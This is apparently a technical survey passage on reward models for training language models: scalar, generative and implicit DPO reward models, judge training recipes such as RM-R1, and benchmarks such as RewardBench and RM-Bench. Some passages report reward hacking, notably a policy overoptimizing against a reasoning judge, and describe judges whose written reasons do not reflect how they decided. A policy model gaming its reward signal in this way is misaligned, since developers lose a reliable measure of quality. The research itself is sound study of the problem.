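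Luo and colleagues also derive a link between principal components and the Bradley–Terry loss, but the derivation doesn't hold as written. They approximate 1 − σ(z) as ½ + cz without giving c, which is −¼. With a negative c, the only solution to their final equation is for every weight to be zero. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

One direction reached 96.4% accuracy on humor, compared with 69.0% for the single scoring layer. The researchers chose it from 100 directions because it scored highest on that same test, so the figure probably overstates its accuracy. They didn't examine every direction by hand, and they warn that some may represent harmful preferences.

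### Testing whether scores adapt to the request

Sometimes the user's preference is clear from the prompt, and the reward model only has to take it into account. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 sets of four responses in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The responses in a set differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure.

For each response, a language model wrote a prompt describing a situation in which that response would be the best of the four. In a set about armed robbery, one user needs a precise definition for legal documents, while another wants a conversational explanation for a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so every set has 12 prompts.

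Random choice would pick the intended response 25% of the time from all four and 50% of the time from a pair. Of the 24 reward models tested, the best at picking from all four was Qwen3-235B, a general language model that Zhou and Li asked to rank the responses. It was right 49.27% of the time. A scalar model from Skywork AI with only 8 billion parameters reached 49.16%, and both were right on about 70% of pairs. But the scalar model gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

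Some models scored below chance. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which rated each response separately from 1 to 10, picked the intended one only 9.59% of the time. Tied ratings are a likely reason, because the benchmark counts a tie for first place as a failure.

The results suggest that reward models often miss preferences that the prompt makes clear. However, language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the checking, while people inspected a random 20% of the sets. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements about which response fits best. The benchmark also covers only style and only English. ArmoRM wasn't among the 24 models tested, so the results don't show whether weights based on the prompt would help.

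## Reward models that write a judgment before scoring

A scalar reward model has to evaluate a response in a single pass through the network. A generative reward model, or *judge*, keeps the base model's language output layer and writes its evaluation as text, so it can work through a proof or list an essay's faults before it gives a verdict. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning require a number or a ranking, so developers have to convert the text into one.

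### Turning a verdict into a reward

A developer can ask the judge whether a response is correct and use the probability that the next token is "Yes" as the reward. If the judge writes its reasoning first, the probability depends on that reasoning, so developers often sample several judgments and average their probabilities. For example, three judgments with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 give a reward of 0.8.

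The judge can also write a score, such as 7 out of 10, which a program then reads from the text. Whole-number scores often tie. Adding up the scores from several judgments makes ties rarer, because four judgments on a scale of 1 to 10 can give any total from 4 to 40.

If the judge compares two responses, its verdict is only "A" or "B". That is enough for DPO, which needs only a winner and a loser. For other uses, a response's share of the votes over several judgments can serve as its reward.

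Voting helps only with errors that vary from one sample to the next. If a judge is right 70% of the time on a particular pair, the majority of five independent judgments will be right 84% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time, so voting makes a consistent mistake more likely.

### From critiques to trained judges

CLoud, from *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024), is a scalar reward model that writes a critique of the response before scoring it. A scoring layer computes the score from the hidden state at the end of the critique. The model learns to write critiques by imitating those of a stronger model. The scoring layer learns from preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and nothing in the training forces the score to agree with the critique.

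GenRM, from *Generative Verifiers* (2024), has no scoring layer. It learns to write "Yes" after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one, using the same loss that trains language models to predict text. A second version learns from example judgments to write its reasoning before the verdict. Its loss therefore depends on how well it predicts the wording of those examples, as well as the correct verdict.

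In 2025, several teams began training judges by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts. DeepSeek-GRM writes its own criteria for each prompt, critiques the responses against them, then scores each one. J1, from Meta, turns both checkable and open-ended prompts into judging tasks with a known right answer. It also rewards verdicts that stay the same when the two responses swap places, to reduce position bias, which a later section covers.

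### How RM-R1 learns to judge

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, describe a full training recipe for judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These are the steps when the base model is an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model:

1. Clean the data. The team began with a public dataset from Skywork AI and removed one source, about 30% of the pairs, because its rejected responses always contained a formatting marker that the preferred ones lacked. Adding code and mathematics pairs brought the total to about 72,000.
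2. Collect example judgments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged about 8,700 of the pairs and explained its reasoning. About a quarter of its judgments were wrong. For those, OpenAI's o3 received the faulty judgment and the right answer, and wrote a corrected version.
3. Imitate the examples. The base model trains on them for one epoch.
4. Practice on the other 64,000 or so pairs. The judge first decides whether the prompt is a chat or a reasoning task. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric and compares the responses against it. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself before looking for errors in the responses. A right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1.

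Step 4 uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. RM-R1 writes seven judgments per pair. If five are right (reward 1) and two are wrong (reward −1), the average reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the right judgments get a weight of 0.63 and the wrong ones −1.58. Training then makes the right judgments more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all seven are right or all seven are wrong, the judge learns nothing about its verdicts from that pair.

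For the 32-billion-parameter model, most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The base model scored 85.8 on RewardBench, and reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 89.5. Adding rubrics and the choice between task types gave 90.8, and starting from the example judgments gave 91.4.

### Accuracy compared with other reward models

Chen and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter model on the same data to give only the answer, but they didn't train a scalar model with the same base model and data. The closest comparison is Skywork AI's 8-billion-parameter scalar model from 2024. It started from Llama 3.1 rather than Qwen2.5, but its dataset also supplied three quarters of RM-R1's pairs. RMB, in the last column, tests helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of situation.

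| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork AI's scalar model, 8B | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| RM-R1, 7B | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 |
| Answer-only judge, 32B | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

At the smaller size, the scalar model was clearly better on RewardBench and somewhat better on RMB, but the judge scored 67.0% on RM-Bench's mathematics questions, against 60.6% for the scalar model. Another 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, built on a model that had already learned long reasoning, reached 83.9% on those questions but only 55.1 on RMB. These results suggest using a written judgment where the judge can check an answer by working it out, and a scalar model, which takes less compute, for much of the rest.

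The 32-billion-parameter results are a better test of whether reasoning helps, because both judges had the same base model and preference pairs. RM-R1, which reasons before answering, averaged 3.8 points more than the answer-only model, with most of the gain on RMB. But RM-R1 also learned from judgments by Claude and o3. Training the answer-only model on those judgments before training it to answer directly raised its average by only 0.4 points.

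### The cost of longer and repeated judgments

A scalar model reads a response in one pass, while a judge runs another pass for every token it writes. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge whose judgments averaged 4,395 tokens. If a model judges every pair in both orders, best-of-16 requires 240 comparisons, which would take about a million tokens at that length.

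When Chen's group trained 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 judges with judgment limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, average accuracy rose with the limit. The benefit of sampling more judgments is less certain. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found only modest gains from majority votes over 5 or 16 judgments, so they used a single judgment for each order of the responses when training policies.

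Chen's group points out that a policy can write its next batch of responses while the judge scores the previous one. If writing takes 60 seconds and scoring takes 50, each batch takes 60 seconds instead of 110. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

### Reasoning judges as teachers

Raychev and colleagues tested whether judges that are more accurate on a fixed set of pairs also train better policies. Their task was creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

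They first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This gold judge gave only an answer, without reasoning first, and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its labels on about 22,000 other pairs to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one judge to give only the answer by imitating the gold labels, and used GRPO to train another to reason before answering.

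The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%. Imitating reasoning written by a larger Qwen3 model gave only 64.7%.

The team then used the judges to train policies with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the team dropped the pair if the two verdicts canceled out. The gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the team converted its choices into Elo ratings. The table shows how far ahead the best policy trained with the answer-only judge was of the best one trained with the reasoning judge.

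| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with the answer-only judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and the interval excludes zero in five of those. The average lead was 126 points, so the gold judge would prefer the answer-only policy's story about two thirds of the time. The intervals cover only the sampling of the gold judge's comparisons, so retraining the models could change the results by more than the intervals indicate.

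Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains. Their ratings fell by an average of 130 points from peak to end, compared with 60 for policies trained by answer-only judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the policy overoptimized against the reasoning judge, whose rating of it rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

Even among reasoning judges, the most accurate one didn't train the best policy. In a smaller experiment, the team saved a judge at seven points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final version, which had 82.3%. A later section covers other evidence that accuracy doesn't fully determine how useful a reward model is.

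Training with larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge gave the best result. Among the reasoning judges, though, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the largest.

The study doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse for training policies, because the reasoning and answer-only judges also learned in different ways. The gold judge may favor policies trained with answer-only judges, because it too was a Qwen3 model that learned to answer without reasoning. A high gold rating also doesn't guarantee good writing. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with an answer-only judge began with the same line.

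In a follow-up, a larger Qwen3 model that hadn't taken part in training compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It chose the answer-only side in 42 pairs (52.5%, with an interval of 41.7% to 63.1%). This is too little evidence to confirm or reject the earlier result, and there were no human judgments. For now, the study gives good reason to test a judge by training a small policy with it, but it is weak evidence for choosing answer-only judges in general.

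### Does the written reason drive the verdict?

Raychev's group suggests that reasoning judges may do worse as teachers because GRPO rewards only the verdict. A judge can then learn reasoning that leads to the right verdict on the training pairs but fails on new kinds of responses.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues measure how often a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason, which they call *spurious correctness*. In their example, a user who froze during a presentation gets one sympathetic reply and one clinical one. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is that the reply's bulleted list is easier to scan.

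To measure this, Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation for each pair, then checks whether the judge's explanation mentions the same deciding point. The table shows results on HelpSteer3 pairs. "Verdict-only" means the usual reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct verdict regardless of the explanation.

| Judge | Right verdicts | Share of those with a wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B, a specialized reasoning judge | 74.7% | 59.0% |
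| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict-only training | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align training | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Rewarding only the verdict made a 14-billion-parameter judge slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse. It had little effect on the reasons of an 8-billion-parameter judge. R-Align bases the reward on the reasons as well, so a right verdict with a wrong reason no longer counts as a success. This improved the reasons of both judges.

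The first two judges in the table, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy. Each was used to train a Qwen3 policy with 8 billion parameters, and the rewards rose in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, code, instruction following and general ability, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Lai and colleagues conclude that wrong reasons cause policies to degrade, but this comparison can't establish that, because the judges also differ in size and training. Their finding that policies trained with R-Align judges did better is more direct evidence.

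The measure depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro. When that model was the judge, only 5.6% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had a wrong reason, the lowest figure of any judge tested, but it was being compared with reference explanations it had written. Another judge might also give a good reason that the reference leaves out.

Even when a judge's explanation is sound, it may not have produced the verdict. The judge could settle on a response early and then write a plausible case for it. Researchers could test this by replacing the explanation with one that favors the other response and checking whether the verdict changes. Written reasons can help developers find suspicious verdicts, but they aren't a reliable record of how the judge decided. Empty replies can also mislead generative judges.

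### Combining specialist judges

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict also makes it harder to train on several subjects. Su and colleagues found that adding safety pairs to a training mix of mathematics and code lowered a judge's average mathematics accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%. They think updates for one subject partly undo those for another. Such a reward also can't be used to identify which part of a long critique was wrong.

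Their method, RM-OPD, first trains separate judges for mathematics, code and safety. A new judge, the *student*, then learns from all of them:

1. The student writes a judgment, and the specialist for that subject calculates how probable it would have found each token.
2. Training compares the two models' probabilities. If the student gave a token a 20% chance and the specialist 40%, the signal is log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69, and the token becomes more probable. If the figures were the other way around, the signal would be −0.69.
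3. Training adjusts for length. Mathematics judgments were long and made up 63% of the tokens, compared with 15% for safety. To give each subject a third of the influence, training multiplies the mathematics signals by about 0.5 and the safety signals by about 2.3.

The specialists also get written criteria for their subject, which the student must learn to apply without being given them. DeepSeek used the same general approach to combine specialist policies for DeepSeek-V4.

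The table shows average accuracy on 16 tests for judges built on two 7-billion-parameter models. The last column gives results from the matching specialist for each test.

| Base model | Mixed training | RM-OPD | Separate specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.5% | 75.4% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.7% | 76.1% | 75.1% |

RM-OPD beat mixed training with both models but beat the specialists with only one. It needs more training because the developer must first train three specialists. Outside the three subjects, the results were uneven. On pairs of creative writing from RMB, the student's accuracy was 65.0%, compared with 67.7% for mixed training. The student trains without the preference labels, so it can also learn the specialists' mistakes.

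### Letting the judge look things up

Reasoning can't supply a fact that the reward model lacks. In an example used to showcase RM-R1, the model compared two lists of sickle-cell symptoms and marked one down partly for including vision loss, a known complication of the disease.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a judge with 7 billion parameters that can search Wikipedia, arXiv papers and the medical database PubMed before giving its verdict. To build training pairs without human labels, they had a language model write a question about a document and then answer it twice, once with the document and once without. They treated the answer written with the document as the better one, and built about 27,000 pairs this way.

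The judge earns 1 point for a correct verdict. Only then can it also earn a bonus of up to half a point for choosing a suitable search tool. Without the bonus, the judge stopped searching and guessed. When it could earn the bonus even with a wrong verdict, it searched far too much.

On new pairs built in the same way, OpenReward was right 91.3% of the time. RM-R1, which couldn't search, reached 68.0% after further training on the same 27,000 pairs. Prompting GPT-4o to use tools raised its accuracy only from 54.1% to 62.8%, so access to search wasn't enough by itself. The test favors OpenReward because the questions came from the kinds of documents it can search. The test's labels are also based on which answer had a source rather than on human judgments of accuracy.

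OpenReward averaged 78.5% on two general benchmarks, PandaLM and RewardBench, barely ahead of RRM-7B, a judge without search, which averaged 78.1%. RRM-7B scored slightly higher on RewardBench. Hu and colleagues also report a large lead over RM-R1 on RewardBench, but they give RM-R1 a score of 68.3, while its developers report 85.2 for the same-size version. Until someone explains the difference, the evidence for search is limited to long, factual answers, where a judge is most likely to lack the information it needs.

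## Reward models implied by direct preference optimization

Developers train scalar reward models and judges specifically to evaluate responses. DPO instead trains a policy on preference pairs, but the trained policy can also score responses. The score measures how much more or less probable training has made a response. A policy used this way is called an *implicit reward model*.

### Deriving the reward from the policy

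Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of RLHF. The policy π should maximize the average, over the responses it writes, of the reward minus the KL penalty:

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Papers on DPO call the starting model, π₀, the *reference model*. The best possible policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, use the definition of π* to rewrite the first expression as

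β log Z(x) − β log[π(y|x) / π*(y|x)].

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The average of the second is β times the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The maximum is therefore at π = π*.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 1.2 and 0.4. If the starting model gives each a 50% chance and β is 1, then Z is 0.5 × 3.32 + 0.5 × 1.49 = 2.41, and the best policy gives them 69% and 31%.

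Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

For the first response in the example, this is log(0.69/0.5) + log 2.41 = 0.32 + 0.88 = 1.2, the reward it started with.

For a real prompt, Z(x) is a sum over far too many responses to compute. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Replacing π* with the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

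L = −log σ(β log[π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)]).

The DPO loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π/π₀) as the score. Minimizing it fits a reward to the labels and produces the best policy for that reward in one step, without reinforcement learning.

### Scoring one pair

The log probabilities in this example are made up, and β is 0.1.

| Response | Log probability, starting model | Log probability, policy | Change | Implicit reward |
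|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −40 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −35 | −38 | −3 | −0.3 |

The difference in rewards is 0.5, so the model predicts a 62% chance that labelers prefer the chosen response, and the loss is 0.47. The next training step makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with a weight of β × (1 − 0.62) = 0.038.

The policy is still more likely to write the rejected response, because the rejected response has a log-probability of −38 and the chosen one has −40. The implicit reward depends only on how much a response's log-probability has changed since the start of training. The loss would also be the same if both log-probabilities had fallen, the chosen response's by 1 and the rejected response's by 6.

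### How the two kinds of model differ

A developer can train a scalar model and an implicit one from the same base model, on the same pairs and with the same Bradley–Terry loss. They differ only in how they turn the network's hidden states into a score. A scalar model applies its scoring layer to the last hidden state, while an implicit model uses the ordinary output layer to compute the probability of each token in the response. The log ratio for the whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens (*Se-DPO*, 2026).

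Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a log ratio of this kind can represent any reward function, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. If one kind of reward model generalizes better than the other, the reason must therefore be what each learns from a limited number of preference pairs.

Computing the implicit score also requires probabilities from two models, the DPO model and the reference model used to train it. *RewardBench* (2024) reports that accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing when responses were scored with a similar but incorrect reference model. Some developers don't document which reference model they used, so outsiders may be unable to score responses properly with their DPO models.

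### The first controlled comparison

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models from Gemma and Mistral models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or LMArena votes, then tested on held-out pairs and on other datasets.

On held-out pairs, the scalar and implicit reward models did about equally well, with the scalar model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the scalar model was ahead in over 90%. For example, when the larger Gemma model was trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit version scored 75.3% on held-out pairs, compared with 71.7% for the scalar version, but 66.3% on the other datasets, compared with 68.3%.

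The group also changed the prompts and the responses separately. In one test, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts came from the same source as before, but a Llama 3 model wrote the responses. The scalar models did better in both. Across all five shifted settings, the implicit models were less accurate than the scalar models by 3 points on average and by 7 points at most.

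In one exception, the smaller Gemma model trained on LMArena votes averaged 60.1 on RewardBench as an implicit reward model and 56.3 as a scalar one.

More recent models show a similar gap. On RMGAP, the benchmark of requests that call for different styles, Zhou and Li found that the 8-billion-parameter scalar model from the Tulu 3 family ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the DPO model built on the same base model.

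### Why the score depends on particular tokens

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Its theory covers a simplified case in which the hidden states stay fixed and training changes only the layer applied to them.

In a scalar model, one training step on a pair changes the score of any other response in proportion to

h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)],

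where h is a response's last hidden state and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose h is (1, 0) for the chosen response, (0, 1) for the rejected one and (0.9, 0.2) for a paraphrase of the chosen one. The result is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the paraphrase's score rises too. Its wording matters only through its hidden state, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states.

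In an implicit model, tokens compete for probability. Suppose the answer to a question is a single token, and labelers prefer "yes" to "no". Training might raise the output layer's raw score for "yes" by 1 and lower its raw score for "no" by 1:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 50% | 77% |
| sure | 30% | 17% |
| no | 15% | 3% |
| never | 5% | 3% |

"Sure" means much the same as "yes", but its probability has fallen by almost half, so its implicit reward has fallen too. The probability of "never" has fallen by the same factor, so "sure" and "never" have equal implicit rewards, and the model has learned nothing about which is better.

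Razin and colleagues prove that whenever the training responses are single tokens and the hidden states are fixed, the implicit model fits the training pairs perfectly, but its accuracy on pairs of tokens it hasn't seen stays at 50% however long it trains. A scalar model can rank unseen tokens correctly if their hidden states separate good answers from bad ones in the same way as those of the training responses.

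With longer responses, the effect of a training step on a new response depends on every combination of a token in that response and a token in the training pair. Matching tokens in similar contexts push the new response's reward in the right direction, but different tokens that could easily replace one another often push it in the wrong direction. Training can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase of a preferred response.

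### Tests with reworded responses and new subjects

The researchers first tested this on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four that disagree, and trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement. Unlike in the theory, training changed the whole network. Both the scalar and implicit models were 100% accurate on new prompts with the same eight responses. When the researchers reworded the responses, for example as "My response would be absolutely", the scalar models remained 100% accurate, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. This is far below chance, so training had taught them to prefer disagreement in the new wording.

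The main experiments used six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on either 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the UltraFeedback test responses. The team checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found that 39 had kept their meaning. Each cell gives the accuracy of the scalar models first and the implicit models second.

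| Test set | Trained on chat | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% / 64.6% | 48.7% / 47.5% |
| The same, paraphrased | 68.7% / 57.9% | 46.7% / 43.3% |
| The same, in French | 64.5% / 61.6% | 48.4% / 47.5% |
| The same, in Spanish | 66.2% / 61.2% | 48.5% / 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% / 59.3% | 97.1% / 97.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% / 73.7% | 98.8% / 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% / 83.0% | 60.4% / 74.0% |

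After chat training, the scalar models were more accurate than the implicit ones on all four versions of UltraFeedback. But paraphrasing lowered accuracy by almost the same amount for both, 6.5 points for the scalar models and 6.7 for the implicit ones, and translation lowered it more for the scalar models. Most of the gap between the two kinds was already present on the original test set. Razin's group argues that a gap there still fits the theory, because held-out responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words.

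Lin and colleagues had found little difference on held-out pairs. They trained on much larger datasets, which may have exposed the implicit models to enough different wordings to narrow the gap.

The gap was larger in mathematics. Scalar and implicit models were both about 97% accurate on held-out pairs, but on RewardBench's mathematics questions the scalar models reached 98.8% while the implicit models were close to chance. The researchers classify the shift to RewardBench as a change of wording within the same subject, but RewardBench is a separate dataset, so its pairs may differ in other ways too.

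The implicit models often did better on new subjects. They scored higher on code after either kind of training, and much higher on RewardBench's mathematics questions after chat training. The theory doesn't account for this advantage, and the researchers leave explaining it to future work.

*RM-Bench* (2024) reports a result that seems to contradict the other comparisons. With each of four training datasets, a DPO model scored 2.0 to 5.3 points higher on the benchmark than a scalar model trained on the same data. Mathematics and code are two of the benchmark's four subjects, while most of the training data was general chat. The DPO models lost their advantage when the team scored responses by the policy's probabilities alone, without the reference model.

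### Is the problem that writing is harder than judging?

Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to write them. This counts against another explanation, suggested by other researchers, that the model might have to learn to write correct answers first because it is also a policy. The model can score every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one without making correct answers more than e^(δ/β) times as probable as they were at the start. If δ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, that factor is about 148. A correct answer with an initial probability of one in a billion could then remain below one in a million, far too rare for the policy to find by sampling.

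One experiment tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points each, implicit models with 1 billion parameters picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for scalar models. Given one attempt per network to write a route, the implicit models never produced a valid one.

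The researchers also tested whether two differences in how the models compute scores explained the gap. Scalar models use only the last hidden state, which might help them, so the researchers trained one on the average hidden state over all the response's tokens. Implicit models use a reference model, which might cause their problems, so the researchers trained one without it. Neither change removed the gap. Generative reward models that answer "Yes" or "No" were about as robust to rewording as scalar models. They also use token probabilities, but their reward depends on the probability of the verdict rather than the probability of the response's own words.

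These experiments support the token explanation over the alternatives, at least for models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on small datasets. They measure accuracy on fixed pairs, so they don't show how much the difference matters when a policy trains on the scores.

### Using a policy to label its own training data

An implicit reward is most useful when a developer already has a DPO model and its reference model. The developer can then score new responses without training anything else. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses these scores for further preference training. Lin and colleagues tested a version of this method, *iterative DPO*:

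1. Train a policy with DPO on labeled pairs.
2. Have it write eight responses to each new prompt, and score them.
3. Treat the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
4. Run DPO on the new pairs, then repeat from step 2.

One experiment compared implicit scores with those of a separate scalar reward model, using a Gemma policy with 2 billion parameters. The first round of DPO raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on Alpaca Eval from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 11.1% when the policy labeled its own data with implicit scores, and to 13.9% when the scalar model labeled the data. The gain from those two rounds was less than a third as large with implicit scores as with the scalar model.

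The main risk is that the policy reinforces its own mistakes. If training has made a bad response more probable, that response has a high implicit reward, so the next round may label it as chosen and make it even more probable. The labels may also favor the wording of the original training data over equally good alternatives. A separate reward model also makes mistakes, but they depend less on what the policy already tends to write.

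Implicit rewards can also score unfinished responses, because the total reward is a sum over tokens. These partial scores could show which step of a solution went wrong without anyone labeling individual steps. However, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits only the total for a finished response, so the partial scores may be misleading. *Se-DPO* found that the tokens with the largest rewards early in training often did not have the largest rewards at the end.

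Before relying on implicit scores, a developer can have people label a few hundred pairs of new responses from the policy and check how often the scores agree with the labels. The sample should include good responses in unfamiliar wording, because the evidence that implicit rewards are unreliable is strongest for those.

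## Testing accuracy and consistency

A benchmark for reward models is a set of prompts with responses that its builders have sorted into better and worse. The reward model scores the responses to each prompt, and its accuracy is the percentage of prompts on which the better response gets the highest score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model that scores two responses 0.41 and 0.40 gets the same credit as one that scores them 3 and −3.

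Guessing gives 50% accuracy with two responses per prompt and 25% with one correct response among four. In the four-response format, the reward model has to score the correct response above all three others. If it got each comparison right 90% of the time and the results were independent, it would get all three right 0.9³ = 73% of the time. The true figure is usually somewhat higher, because all three comparisons use the same score for the correct response. The four-response format is also closer to best-of-N, where a single overrated response can be chosen over better ones.

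### RewardBench and its successors

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse response, in four categories: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. By the end of 2024, leading reward models scored 95% or more.

Reward models may owe some of their accuracy on RewardBench to shortcuts, such as recognizing how an answer is laid out. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed that every correct mathematics solution in RewardBench put its final answer in a box, while every wrong one put it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two layouts, one leading model's accuracy on these questions fell from 95% to 73%.

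*RewardBench 2* pairs most of its 1,865 prompts with four responses. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from chatbot users, so they are unlikely to appear in other tests. The last column shows the results of Skywork AI's 8-billion-parameter scalar model, whose average of 84.1 was the highest in the paper.

| Subject | Prompts | What is wrong with the worse responses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
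| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | They reach the wrong answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply or refuse when they shouldn't | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | They drift from the question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several others are right | 81.2 |

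Liu and colleagues later reported 86.5 for a version also trained on pairs with reversed labels. The overall score is a plain average of the six subject scores, so each Ties question counts almost five times as much as a Focus question.

The Ties questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have many right answers. The reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one. It gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 2.4, the order is correct, but the gap of 0.2 is smaller than the spread of 0.4. A policy trained on those scores would gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by switching from "brown" to "green".

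*RM-Bench* tests whether a reward model can detect a small error when style favors the wrong response. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote both the correct response and the wrong one. In one example, the wrong response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement rather than superposition. A leading reward model scored the correct response 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

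Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three are *easy*, because the correct response has the more elaborate style. Three are *normal*, because the styles match, and three are *hard*, because the wrong response is more elaborate.

In October 2024, the best model averaged 70.1%, with 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Averages can hide different biases. The chat model SOLAR, used as an implicit reward model, scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, so it seems to have given plain answers higher scores. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported an average of about 96% for their best model. The next section covers biases toward length and style.

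### What accuracy predicts

A benchmark saves developers money only if its scores predict how well a reward model will work in practice. *RewardBench 2* tested this for best-of-N sampling with 113 reward models. For each prompt, every reward model chose among 16 responses that an instruction-tuned Tulu 3 model had written. The prompts came from seven tests, including tests of mathematics, code and factual recall. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the average results of the responses they chose.

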